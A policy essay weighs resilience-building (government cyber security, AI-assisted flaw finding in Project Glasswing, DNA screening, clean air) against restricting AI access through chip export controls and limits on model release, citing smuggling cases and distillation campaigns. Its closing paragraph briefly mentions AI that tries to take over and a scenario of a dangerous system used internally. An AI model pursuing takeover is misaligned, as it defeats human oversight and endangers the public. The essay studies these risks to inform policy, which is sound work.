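The British government has called cyber attack a top threat since 2010. It supported its first security strategy with £650 million in 2011 and the next with £1.9 billion, and in 2022 it promised that its most important functions would be "significantly hardened" by 2025. *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found that the government would miss that target.

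Until 2023, departments graded their own security. The government estimated from those grades that a quarter of its organisations met the minimum standard. It then asked departments to identify their most critical systems and had independent reviewers assess 58 of them. The reviewers found weaknesses in basics such as tracking equipment and planning for an attack. Officials told ministers that the risk was extremely high.

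The reviewers didn't look at "legacy" systems, which are outdated but still in use, often without updates from their makers. In March 2024, departments reported at least 228 of these systems and gave 63 the worst risk rating. They had no fully funded repair plan for 120 of the 228, just over half.

In 2021 the government gave departments £1.3 billion for security and old systems, but from 2023 some of them cut back their security programmes to pay for other priorities. A third of central government's cyber security jobs were vacant or filled by temporary staff, which departments blamed on low salaries and the civil service's hiring process. The government had noticed the danger, chosen a strategy and funded it, none of which required a forecast about AI.

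Weak security at NHS suppliers has already delayed patients' care. In June 2024, a cyberattack on a company that ran laboratory tests for hospitals in south-east London led two NHS trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures.

The government has made slow progress since the audit. Computer Weekly reported that a parliamentary committee questioned four senior IT officials about it in March 2025. A bill to strengthen the country's cyber defences, announced in July 2024, reached Parliament in November 2025. In January 2026 the government published a new plan for its own systems, backed by about £210 million. The auditors had said that even meeting the 2025 targets by 2030 would be "ambitious", according to Computing's *UK ‘falling significantly behind’ cybersecurity goals, NAO*.

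Independent review was itself an improvement, because ministers now know how bad the problem is. But the audit covered only central government, not local councils.

### American services that nearly lapsed

Cybersecurity defenders everywhere rely on routine public services. The CVE list gives each known software flaw a number, so that a hospital and its supplier know they mean the same one. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST, adds how serious the flaw is and which products have it. In February 2024 NIST sharply cut back this work because it couldn't keep up, and thousands of flaws accumulated without the extra information. On 15 April 2025, the nonprofit that runs the CVE list warned that its federal contract would expire the next day. The government extended the contract at the last moment, for 11 months.

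The contract came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which lost about a third of its own staff in 2025. CISA would normally have led efforts to get water and gas suppliers help from technology companies. Axios pointed out in *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) that when Mythos appeared, the government had just spent a year cutting the agency's resources and was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic.

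CISA also ended its agreement with the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that runs a service sharing threat warnings with state and local governments, StateScoop reports. The service has continued by charging its members. More than 5,000 organisations have joined as paying members, according to the center's *Standing Strong Together*, compared with roughly 18,000 members when the federal government funded the service. Those that left probably include many of the poorest.

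Meanwhile, defenders had less time to fix flaws before attackers used them. Google's security firm Mandiant found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and 2019, but only five days in 2023. In its 2025 report on data breaches, Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 54% of the flaws it studied in devices that connect their networks to the internet, and that the median fix took 32 days. Mandiant's five days and Verizon's 32 aren't strictly comparable, because Mandiant counted only flaws that attackers exploited, and attackers never exploit most flaws. But both figures predate Mythos, which makes finding and exploiting flaws much faster.

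### A head start for defenders

The most direct attempt to give defenders extra time came from a company, Anthropic. In April 2026, it let selected organisations use its Mythos model to search for flaws in their own software while keeping the model from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 others. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

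In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The EU's cybersecurity agency also joined the project, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Starting with large suppliers was sensible, since when Microsoft fixes a flaw, every hospital that installs the update gets the fix. It also worked well where the supplier had staff to do the repairs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that companies checking their own code with one of its public models had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

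Open-source software was much harder. Volunteers maintain many of the free programs that companies build into their products, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in such software:

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
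| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic says that it and its security firms have confirmed many other flaws that they haven't had the capacity to report, so some of the delay occurred before maintainers heard anything. It sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, which saved its reviewers time but left maintainers to sort through them.

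Critics think even the 12% is too high. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in the detailed ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside its totals, and only 15 new ones since September. Anthropic's totals don't match that count. They show fixes rising from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period, which would be decent progress. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier had made a similar complaint in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), writing that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem.

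Many of the unfixed flaws may not matter much. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that severe. A maintainer who ignores a report may be overworked, or may have correctly decided that the flaw is harmless.

Too few people can tell the difference and write the repair, but governments can pay for them by ordinary means. Germany, for example, has funded the upkeep of open-source software through its Sovereign Tech Fund since 2022. From January 2027, Anthropic will also include a draft fix with some of its reports and try to agree on a manageable pace with projects that have many flaws, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*.

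The head start was always going to be short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

### What reached hospitals, schools and towns

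Hospitals and public utilities are often slow to install fixes. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that publishing a fix can then make matters worse for them, because it also reveals the flaw to attackers.

Few such places could use Mythos themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic offered smaller state and local governments up to $100,000 each in credits for its public models, in a programme separate from Glasswing, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches 15m cyber defense program*. The programme had room for 100 members, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026), while the United States has about 90,000 local governments. One member could help many others, for example if a state checked software that all its towns use, but most towns will have to rely on someone else. The Center for Internet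 Security (2026) announced another pilot, with OpenAI, in September.

The federal government's effort to help rural hospitals began in South Carolina in October. *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* (Starks, 2026) describes a six-month scheme in which companies such as Microsoft and Cisco provide free services. They are to find and replace risky old devices and supply backup equipment, so that a hospital can still provide critical care after an attack. A hospital with a fifteen-year-old scanner needs this kind of help. But the scheme covers one state, and the government hasn't said what will happen after the six months. Healthcare organisations reported 804 large data breaches in 2025, affecting more than 140 million people.

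Schools have had a larger programme, though not one designed for AI. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission set aside $200 million over three years for cyber security in schools and libraries. It received 2,734 applications asking for $3.7 billion, more than 18 times as much. The applicants had noticed the problem and knew roughly what they wanted to buy, but the commission turned most of them away for lack of money.

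Replacing old equipment is also risky. In November 2026 a computer failure stopped flights across the United States for hours, within about a week of outages at Microsoft and several banks. Skinner (2026), in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, reports that officials found no evidence of an attack and said the flight stoppage began during an upgrade. President Trump blamed "very, very old equipment that had a heart attack". Narayanan and Kapoor had used American air traffic control as their example of an institution that fails to modernise. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle with similar upgrades while AI keeps finding flaws in their existing systems.

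### DNA orders and indoor air

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, which ought to be one of the easier defences because the number of suppliers is manageable and they know what they are selling. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010, and a 2024 framework required scientists with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. By then, 15 years after the first guidance, American suppliers still had no general legal duty to screen.

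Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, is also voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology law that the European Parliament and member states still had to agree on.

Many of the biggest suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily, but this leaves gaps. In 2024, researchers at MIT reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in an authorised test. A common legal standard with regular testing would cost less than almost any other defence against engineered viruses and would require no new inventions. Governments have had a long time to write one.

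Clean indoor air costs much more and involves far more people. ASHRAE, the American society that writes ventilation standards, took only about six months to write a standard for controlling airborne infections, which it published in 2023. But the standard is voluntary unless a building code or a contract requires it.

American schools had an unusually good chance to clean their air during the Covid epidemic, because Congress gave them about $190 billion in relief that they could spend on ventilation, among other things. In early 2022 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention surveyed 420 public schools. About 39% had replaced or upgraded their heating and ventilation systems, and 28% used high-grade portable filters in classrooms. Even then, the share of schools using filters was lower than the 45% of people that Buterin's measures would have to reach to stop a disease like the original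 Covid.

Germicidal ultraviolet light is an even older idea. In the late 1930s the engineer William Wells put lamps in some Philadelphia classrooms, and during a measles epidemic in 1941 far fewer children there caught the disease. Later trials had mixed results, perhaps because children also caught measles on the bus and at home. Newer lamps use far-UVC, a wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so they can shine directly into an occupied room.

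These lamps still typically cost hundreds of dollars or more each, and they produce some ozone, so rooms also need ventilation. Expert bodies disagree about how much exposure is safe. The US Environmental Protection Agency can act against false claims about the lamps but doesn't check that they work before they go on sale. A head teacher who wants to buy one therefore has little official help to tell a good lamp from a useless one. A government could test the lamps and publish the results with modest effort, and this might increase adoption as much as a subsidy would.

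### The best-prepared country in the world

In October 2019, two American research organisations, working with The Economist's research arm, published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first, with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain came second. New Zealand was 35th, with 54.

The United States eventually recorded more than a million Covid deaths, while New Zealand had almost no excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal times) during the first two years of the pandemic. The American government had excellent laboratories, but in February 2020 the CDC sent out faulty test kits, and the problem took weeks to fix while the virus spread.

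The index mostly measured whether a country had resources such as plans, laboratories and trained staff. It couldn't measure whether leaders would use them well or whether people would follow advice. The United States scored very poorly on access to healthcare, but this had little effect on its total.

Researchers disagree about whether the scores predicted anything. Some early studies found that countries with higher scores reported more deaths, but the comparison was unfair because rich countries tend to have higher scores, older populations and more complete death counts. Bollyky and colleagues, in the Lancet in 2022, adjusted for age and other differences across 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infections or deaths per infection. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

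In 2023, Ledesma and colleagues reached a different answer in BMJ Global Health. They used estimates of excess deaths to correct for poor counting, adjusted for age, and found that countries with higher scores had lower death rates on average, though the United States was an exception. Some of the researchers had helped create the index, and in countries with poor death records, excess deaths are estimated with a model. Excess deaths are still a better measure than official counts, so preparation probably did help on average, but a country's score is a poor guide to what its government will do.

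Britain had a similar experience with computer security. Government departments looked safer when they graded themselves than when outsiders tested their systems. A government would learn more about whether a hospital could survive a cyberattack by having it practise a day without computers than by asking whether it has a plan.

### A vaccine in eleven months

Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that governments can move fast. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December. The US government paid companies to build factories and make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This saved time without skipping trials, though taxpayers would have lost the money if a trial had failed.

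The US government spent most of its money for mRNA vaccines after the harm had begun. Lalani and colleagues, writing in the BMJ in 2023, found that it had invested at least $31.9 billion in these vaccines, the kind that Pfizer and Moderna made for Covid. Only $337 million of that, about 1%, came before the pandemic. This early money was very good value. It helped pay for work on related viruses, in which scientists learned how to hold a key protein in the right shape for a vaccine.

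The government didn't keep up the investment, even though mRNA vaccines had worked in the pandemic. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, more than the pre-pandemic total in Lalani's study. Officials said the vaccines didn't protect well enough against infections such as flu and Covid, a judgement that many scientists rejected.

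The vaccine effort also relied on emergency authorisation and a legal shield against lawsuits, both of which depended on emergency declarations. Bypassing normal procedures in this way makes a policy more extraordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. But Congress provided the money, and the effort mostly involved paying companies to act rather than restricting what they could do. Buterin's defences would probably need a similar kind of emergency spending before an emergency happens.

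### Why the year-2000 repair worked

In the 1990s, many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. A bank might calculate a century of interest, or a hospital's system might get a patient's age wrong. Organisations around the world spent years finding and fixing the affected programs. The US government spent about $8.5 billion on its own systems, and the Commerce Department estimated the cost to the whole country at around $100 billion. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, although the United States lost information from some spy satellites for a few days.

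The federal government used ordinary methods. The president appointed a coordinator in early 1998. A congressional subcommittee gave each department a public grade every few months, and officials hated getting an F. Congress provided over $3 billion extra and passed a law that made it legally safer for companies to tell one another what they had found.

Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy started late, spent much less, and had few problems too. Some of the American spending was probably unnecessary. But late starters benefited from repairs that software companies had already made to products sold worldwide, and could fix small failures as they appeared. As with any disaster that doesn't happen, it is hard to know how much worse things would have been without the repairs.

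The year-2000 problem was unusually easy to act on. Nobody could postpone the date. Engineers knew what the fault was and could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. Each bank or ministry owned its own systems and would suffer if they failed, so it was clear who had to do the work.

Governments have less to help them prepare for harms from AI. Security firms have confirmed thousands of the software flaws that Claude found, but nobody knows when an attacker will use one, and the volunteer who maintains the program may not have time to fix it. DNA screening has a known weakness and it is clear who is responsible for fixing it, but governments have delayed because nobody knows when the harm would come. Cleaning indoor air is harder still, because a landlord who pays for a filter gets little of the benefit.

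Governments can supply some of what is missing by specifying what must be fixed, who must fix it and by when. Since 2021, CISA has published a list of security flaws that attackers are already using, and federal agencies have to fix each one by a deadline, initially about two weeks for new flaws. CISA didn't need emergency powers for this. But the rule doesn't bind hospitals or towns, and they would mostly miss deadlines that came without money. Politicians can also postpone deadlines they set themselves, as the EU did with its AI Act.

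### How far ordinary policymaking goes

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most of these defences need no extraordinary powers. Replacing a ministry's old computers takes a budget and some engineers. Requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders takes an ordinary law, and keeping the CVE list going takes renewing a contract on time. None of these measures restricts what AI companies may release.

But their claim makes the task sound smaller than it has been in practice. Ordinary policymaking also produced Britain's half-funded repairs and the last-minute rescue of the CVE list. Governments usually failed by starting well and then stopping the funding, or by funding a pilot that reached few of the people who needed it. Public pressure and a fixed date got the year-2000 repair finished, and daily deaths did much the same for vaccines. To build resilience to AI, governments would have to keep going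 without any of these pressures.

This matters less for defences that a large supplier can deliver by itself, as Mozilla did with Firefox. It matters most for rural hospitals and town halls, which need people and equipment on site, and for Buterin's air filters and sensors.

The South Carolina pilot ends in April 2027. Extending it to other states would take an appropriation from Congress and some staff to run it, both routine parts of policymaking.

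## Whether restricting access would ask less of governments

A government that struggles to protect rural hospitals might find it easier to keep dangerous AI away from would-be attackers. There are thousands of hospitals, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and even fewer make the chips. But a government's weakness is a reason to prefer restriction only if restricting access takes much less state capacity than building resilience.

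### The case for keeping AI scarce

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the fullest case for nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Unlike ideas, chips are physical objects that can be guarded, and developers need tens of thousands of them to train a leading model.

Anyone selling such chips would apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence that names the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. The chips could also help show where they are by exchanging signals with computers in known places. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be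 within about 200 kilometres of the computer. That is often enough to identify the country, and a chip in the wrong country could shut itself down.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want countries to agree not to publish the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. Companies selling access to such a model would check their customers' identities, so a university laboratory could use it but an anonymous account couldn't.

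Much of this could start quickly, because BIS already issues licences. American law also exempts export controls from most of the procedures that make other federal rules take years. The President could tighten the controls without waiting for Congress, and hospitals would not have to install anything.

Export controls have political support too. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman saying on 3 December that senators were "of one mind" on national security and the rule of law. Such agreement helps a government make decisions and find money, and programmes to replace old computers have mostly lacked it.

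Thompson describes another reason to value even a short delay. If AI learns to improve itself, the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage, so a lead of a few months could matter for decades.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation won't stop misuse permanently, and they want policymakers to use the time it gives them to make society more resilient. They also doubt that AI companies could keep their secrets from a rival superpower. Trying would take years and drive away foreign researchers, so Hendrycks and colleagues aim to keep dangerous models from terrorists instead. China has to do the same, and they think it would out of self-interest, as the Cold War rivals did with nuclear materials.

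Part of the plan already allows for weak government. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making developers partly liable for misuse instead of licensing the safeguards inside AI models, because most agencies "lack the expertise" to identify the best safeguards.

### What the chip controls have required

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there are four years of evidence on what looks like the easiest part of restricting access.

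*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since November 2025, in which prosecutors have charged eleven people and identified about $974 million in diverted hardware and related payments. The alleged methods were simple. A Florida company with a name like an estate agency's sent chips through Malaysia and Thailand, and a Texas company labelled its shipments "adapter modules". In the largest case, three people linked to the server maker Super Micro allegedly sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent $510 million worth on to China.

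One of the three pleaded guilty in October 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), the scheme began around October 2023 and prosecutors brought charges 29 months later, in March 2026. Long before the charges, anyone could download a model better than the best closed model of October 2023.

Nobody knows how many chips got through unnoticed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded at the December hearing that buyers had improperly diverted computers containing its chips (BNN Bloomberg, *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted*, 2026). Huang's defence is that Nvidia didn't know. Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials told the company.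 Officials either knew about the diversion and failed to enforce the rules as sales continued, or failed to notice it.

Some of the gaps didn't require smuggling. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Chinese developers can also rent time on chips in another country. Senators cited reports of this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

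BIS issued a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, more than four years after the first controls. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts sales involving outside data centres and countries under arms embargoes, and requires licences for five additional countries. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. BIS used an "interim final rule", which an agency can put into effect before it has dealt with public comments, so legal procedure explains little of the delay.

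BIS also has a small budget for policing exports of many kinds of sensitive technology. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports that in 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had given the agency, or 10.5% of its budget. That implies a total of about $190 million a year. The hardware and payments in the four smuggling cases add up to about five times that amount.

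The government has since raised its penalties but slowed its training and outreach, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. Announcing heavy fines takes little effort, but small exporters can't follow rules they don't understand. Officials who talk to companies less may also hear about fewer suspicious buyers. Congress is considering bills on chip tracking, which would help inspectors only if BIS had enough staff to follow up on the alerts.

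These leaks don't prove that the controls have failed. Smuggled chips are harder to get and probably more expensive, so Chinese developers may be further behind than they would otherwise be. But the controls rely on a small agency that learns of a problem late and takes years to correct it, which is much what critics expect from a resilience programme.

### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since late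 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also say the companies got round regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations".

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They object to companies disguising their requests, breaking the terms of use and copying abilities that American developers meant to protect. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained this way. That weakens Buterin's use of DeepSeek to show how cheap it has become to train a leading model.

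Oddly, the advisory lists GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain this. But the agencies' main claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. If so, chip controls can only partly limit them, because a company that trains on the answers of another company's models needs less computing power of its own.

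The agencies' three main recommendations are that AI companies look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share information with one another and with cloud platforms and resellers. These measures involve many more organisations than the few that train leading models. Honest customers may also get worse answers if a company mistakes them for copiers.

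Restricting access would itself make distillation harder, because a developer has to query a model to collect its answers as training data. The advisory says Moonshot extracted significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. If Anthropic had offered Fable 5 only to trusted defenders, Kimi K3 might have taken longer to build.

### How long a capability stays scarce

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models on 3 December 2026. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka looked back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Export controls don't stop Amazon from buying chips, so the lag must also depend on what companies choose to build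 and publish.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months on METR's measure of task length. Mozilla favours open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's average of four months. Open models are further behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best of them level with closed models from six to seven months earlier.

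These lags roughly show how much time a government could gain by restricting only closed models. If it stopped American companies from releasing any model that was unusually good at hacking, then on current trends somebody would publish a similar model about seven months later. The delay might be longer, because companies' private models are ahead of their public ones and because distillation would be harder. To gain much more time, the government would have to stop open-weight releases too, including those from China. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

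*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Helen Toner, 2025) explains why such a restriction gets harder to maintain. Training the world's best model costs more each year, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls. If that cost fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $400,000 after five years. A government worried about terrorists has to restrict a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, so it can't watch only the newest and largest models.

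Toner therefore treats the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She supports short delays to lengthen it. She also wants better forecasts, which would let defenders start earlier without anyone restricting AI. She criticises Hendrycks and colleagues for wanting to restrict access indefinitely, but they too describe restriction as a way to gain time.

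### What defenders could finish in seven months

By early November 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had been running for about seven months, roughly the current lag in hacking, so its results give a good idea of what defenders can do in that time. The table adds some other defences from the record.

| Defence | Past record | Ready in seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies patch their own software | Over 2,100 flaws in three weeks | Many flaws, yes |
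| Volunteers patch open-source software | About 12% of reported flaws in seven months | Mostly not |
| Companies help rural hospitals | A six-month pilot in one state | Perhaps in that state |
| Experts write a standard for clean indoor air | About six months | Yes, but only on paper |
| Scientists develop a vaccine | 11 months, with emergency funding | No |
| Britain secures its government computers | Promised in 2022, and 2030 would be "ambitious" | No |

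There is no equally direct measure of the lag for biology. If it matched the overall figure of 93 days, defenders would have about three months. American officials failed to revise the rules on screening DNA orders in a similar period, 90 days. A government with a draft law ready could still require screening in that time, but it couldn't install air filters in most schools.

The earlier example of 1,000 hospitals with a shared weakness shows how delay and repair work together. If half of the exposed hospitals fix the weakness every h months, the number still exposed after t months is:

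1,000 × 2^(−t/h)

If half of the remaining hospitals finish repairs every three months (h = 3), 500 are still exposed after three months and about 200 after seven. It takes about 20 months for the number to fall below ten. If extra money and staff let half of the remaining hospitals finish every month, only about eight would still be exposed after seven months. Tripling the speed of repair has the same effect as tripling the delay. If nobody makes repairs, all the hospitals are still exposed when the delay ends, however long it was.

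### The two strategies step by step

| Step | Restricting access | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: information needed | Where the chips are, what unreleased models can do, and who is copying them | Which computers, suppliers and buildings are exposed |
| Decide: who has to act | A few agencies and companies for a short delay; China and other countries too for a long one | Legislatures, regulators, towns, and thousands of suppliers and owners |
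| Obtain power and money | Existing law covers chip exports, but a ban on open-weight models would probably need a new one | Mostly ordinary laws, with large budgets |
| Carry out: if one part fails | One published model can reach everyone | Usually one place is exposed and the others keep their defences |
| Correct mistakes | Officials can lift a restriction, but nobody can recall a published model | Owners can repair most failures, often one site at a time |

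A short restriction on a few American companies clearly requires less of a government than adaptation does. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public though no law required it to. A government could require such a delay with a small expert staff, but it would still need to know what an unreleased model could do.

A long restriction requires much more of governments. In their Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that real enforcement would have to cover paid online access as well as open-weight models. They ask whether supporters would also require approval for every new model or stop AI researchers from moving between countries. Bernardi and colleagues likewise expect limits on the spread of AI to become less feasible as more developers appear.

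The two strategies are also hardest for governments at different times. Restriction is easiest at first, when few companies have the capability, and gets harder as the cost of matching them falls. Resilience needs a lot of money at the start, when hospitals must replace old equipment. It still needs maintenance afterwards, because filters clog and software goes out of date, but a new dangerous model doesn't usually make all the earlier work useless.

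Weak state capacity is therefore a fair reason to prefer restricting access for a few months, but a poor reason to rely on it for years, because by then the government would need more inspectors, intelligence and foreign cooperation than the chip controls have had.

### Using the delay

Many people on both sides would accept a short restriction to gain time, combined with investment in resilience during that time. Toner recommends a version of this, as do Hendrycks and colleagues, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a delay could help defenders. They differ mainly over how long the restriction should last and how much power the government should have to enforce it.

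The combination needs both kinds of capacity at once, and some agencies would have to provide both. CISA, already short of staff, helped write the advisory on distillation and would normally also help protect water and gas suppliers. The Commerce Department contains both BIS, which enforces the chip controls, and NIST, which fell behind in describing software flaws. Experts who are testing an unreleased model also have less time to help hospitals prepare for it.

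Restriction might also make resilience seem less urgent. Hendrycks and colleagues hope instead that policymakers will be more willing to spend once AI is prominent and has made the country richer. That could happen, but governments have often cut back their defences when no disaster was forcing them to act. A delay with a published end date might help, as the fixed date did with the year-2000 repair. Officials could tell hospitals when they expected attackers to get the new capability, and they couldn't postpone that date simply by changing a law.

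Better forecasting would relieve some of the pressure on both kinds of capacity. Suppose a testing institute forecasts a hacking capability a year before any company has it, and open-weight models match it seven months after that. Defenders would then have 19 months to prepare. If the number of exposed hospitals halves every three months, about 12 of the 1,000 would still be exposed at the end, compared with about 200 if they had started only when the capability appeared. This works only if the hospitals get money to replace old equipment based on a forecast, before anyone has demonstrated an attack.

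Toner's argument is about misuse, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI that tries to take over. She thinks export controls are more realistic when the aim is to limit who can build the largest computing clusters, since these may need hundreds of thousands of chips. Chips whose location can be confirmed might also help countries verify an agreement, such as one like Buterin's soft pause. However, keeping AI from the public wouldn't have stopped the dangerous system in *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain was already using it internally.
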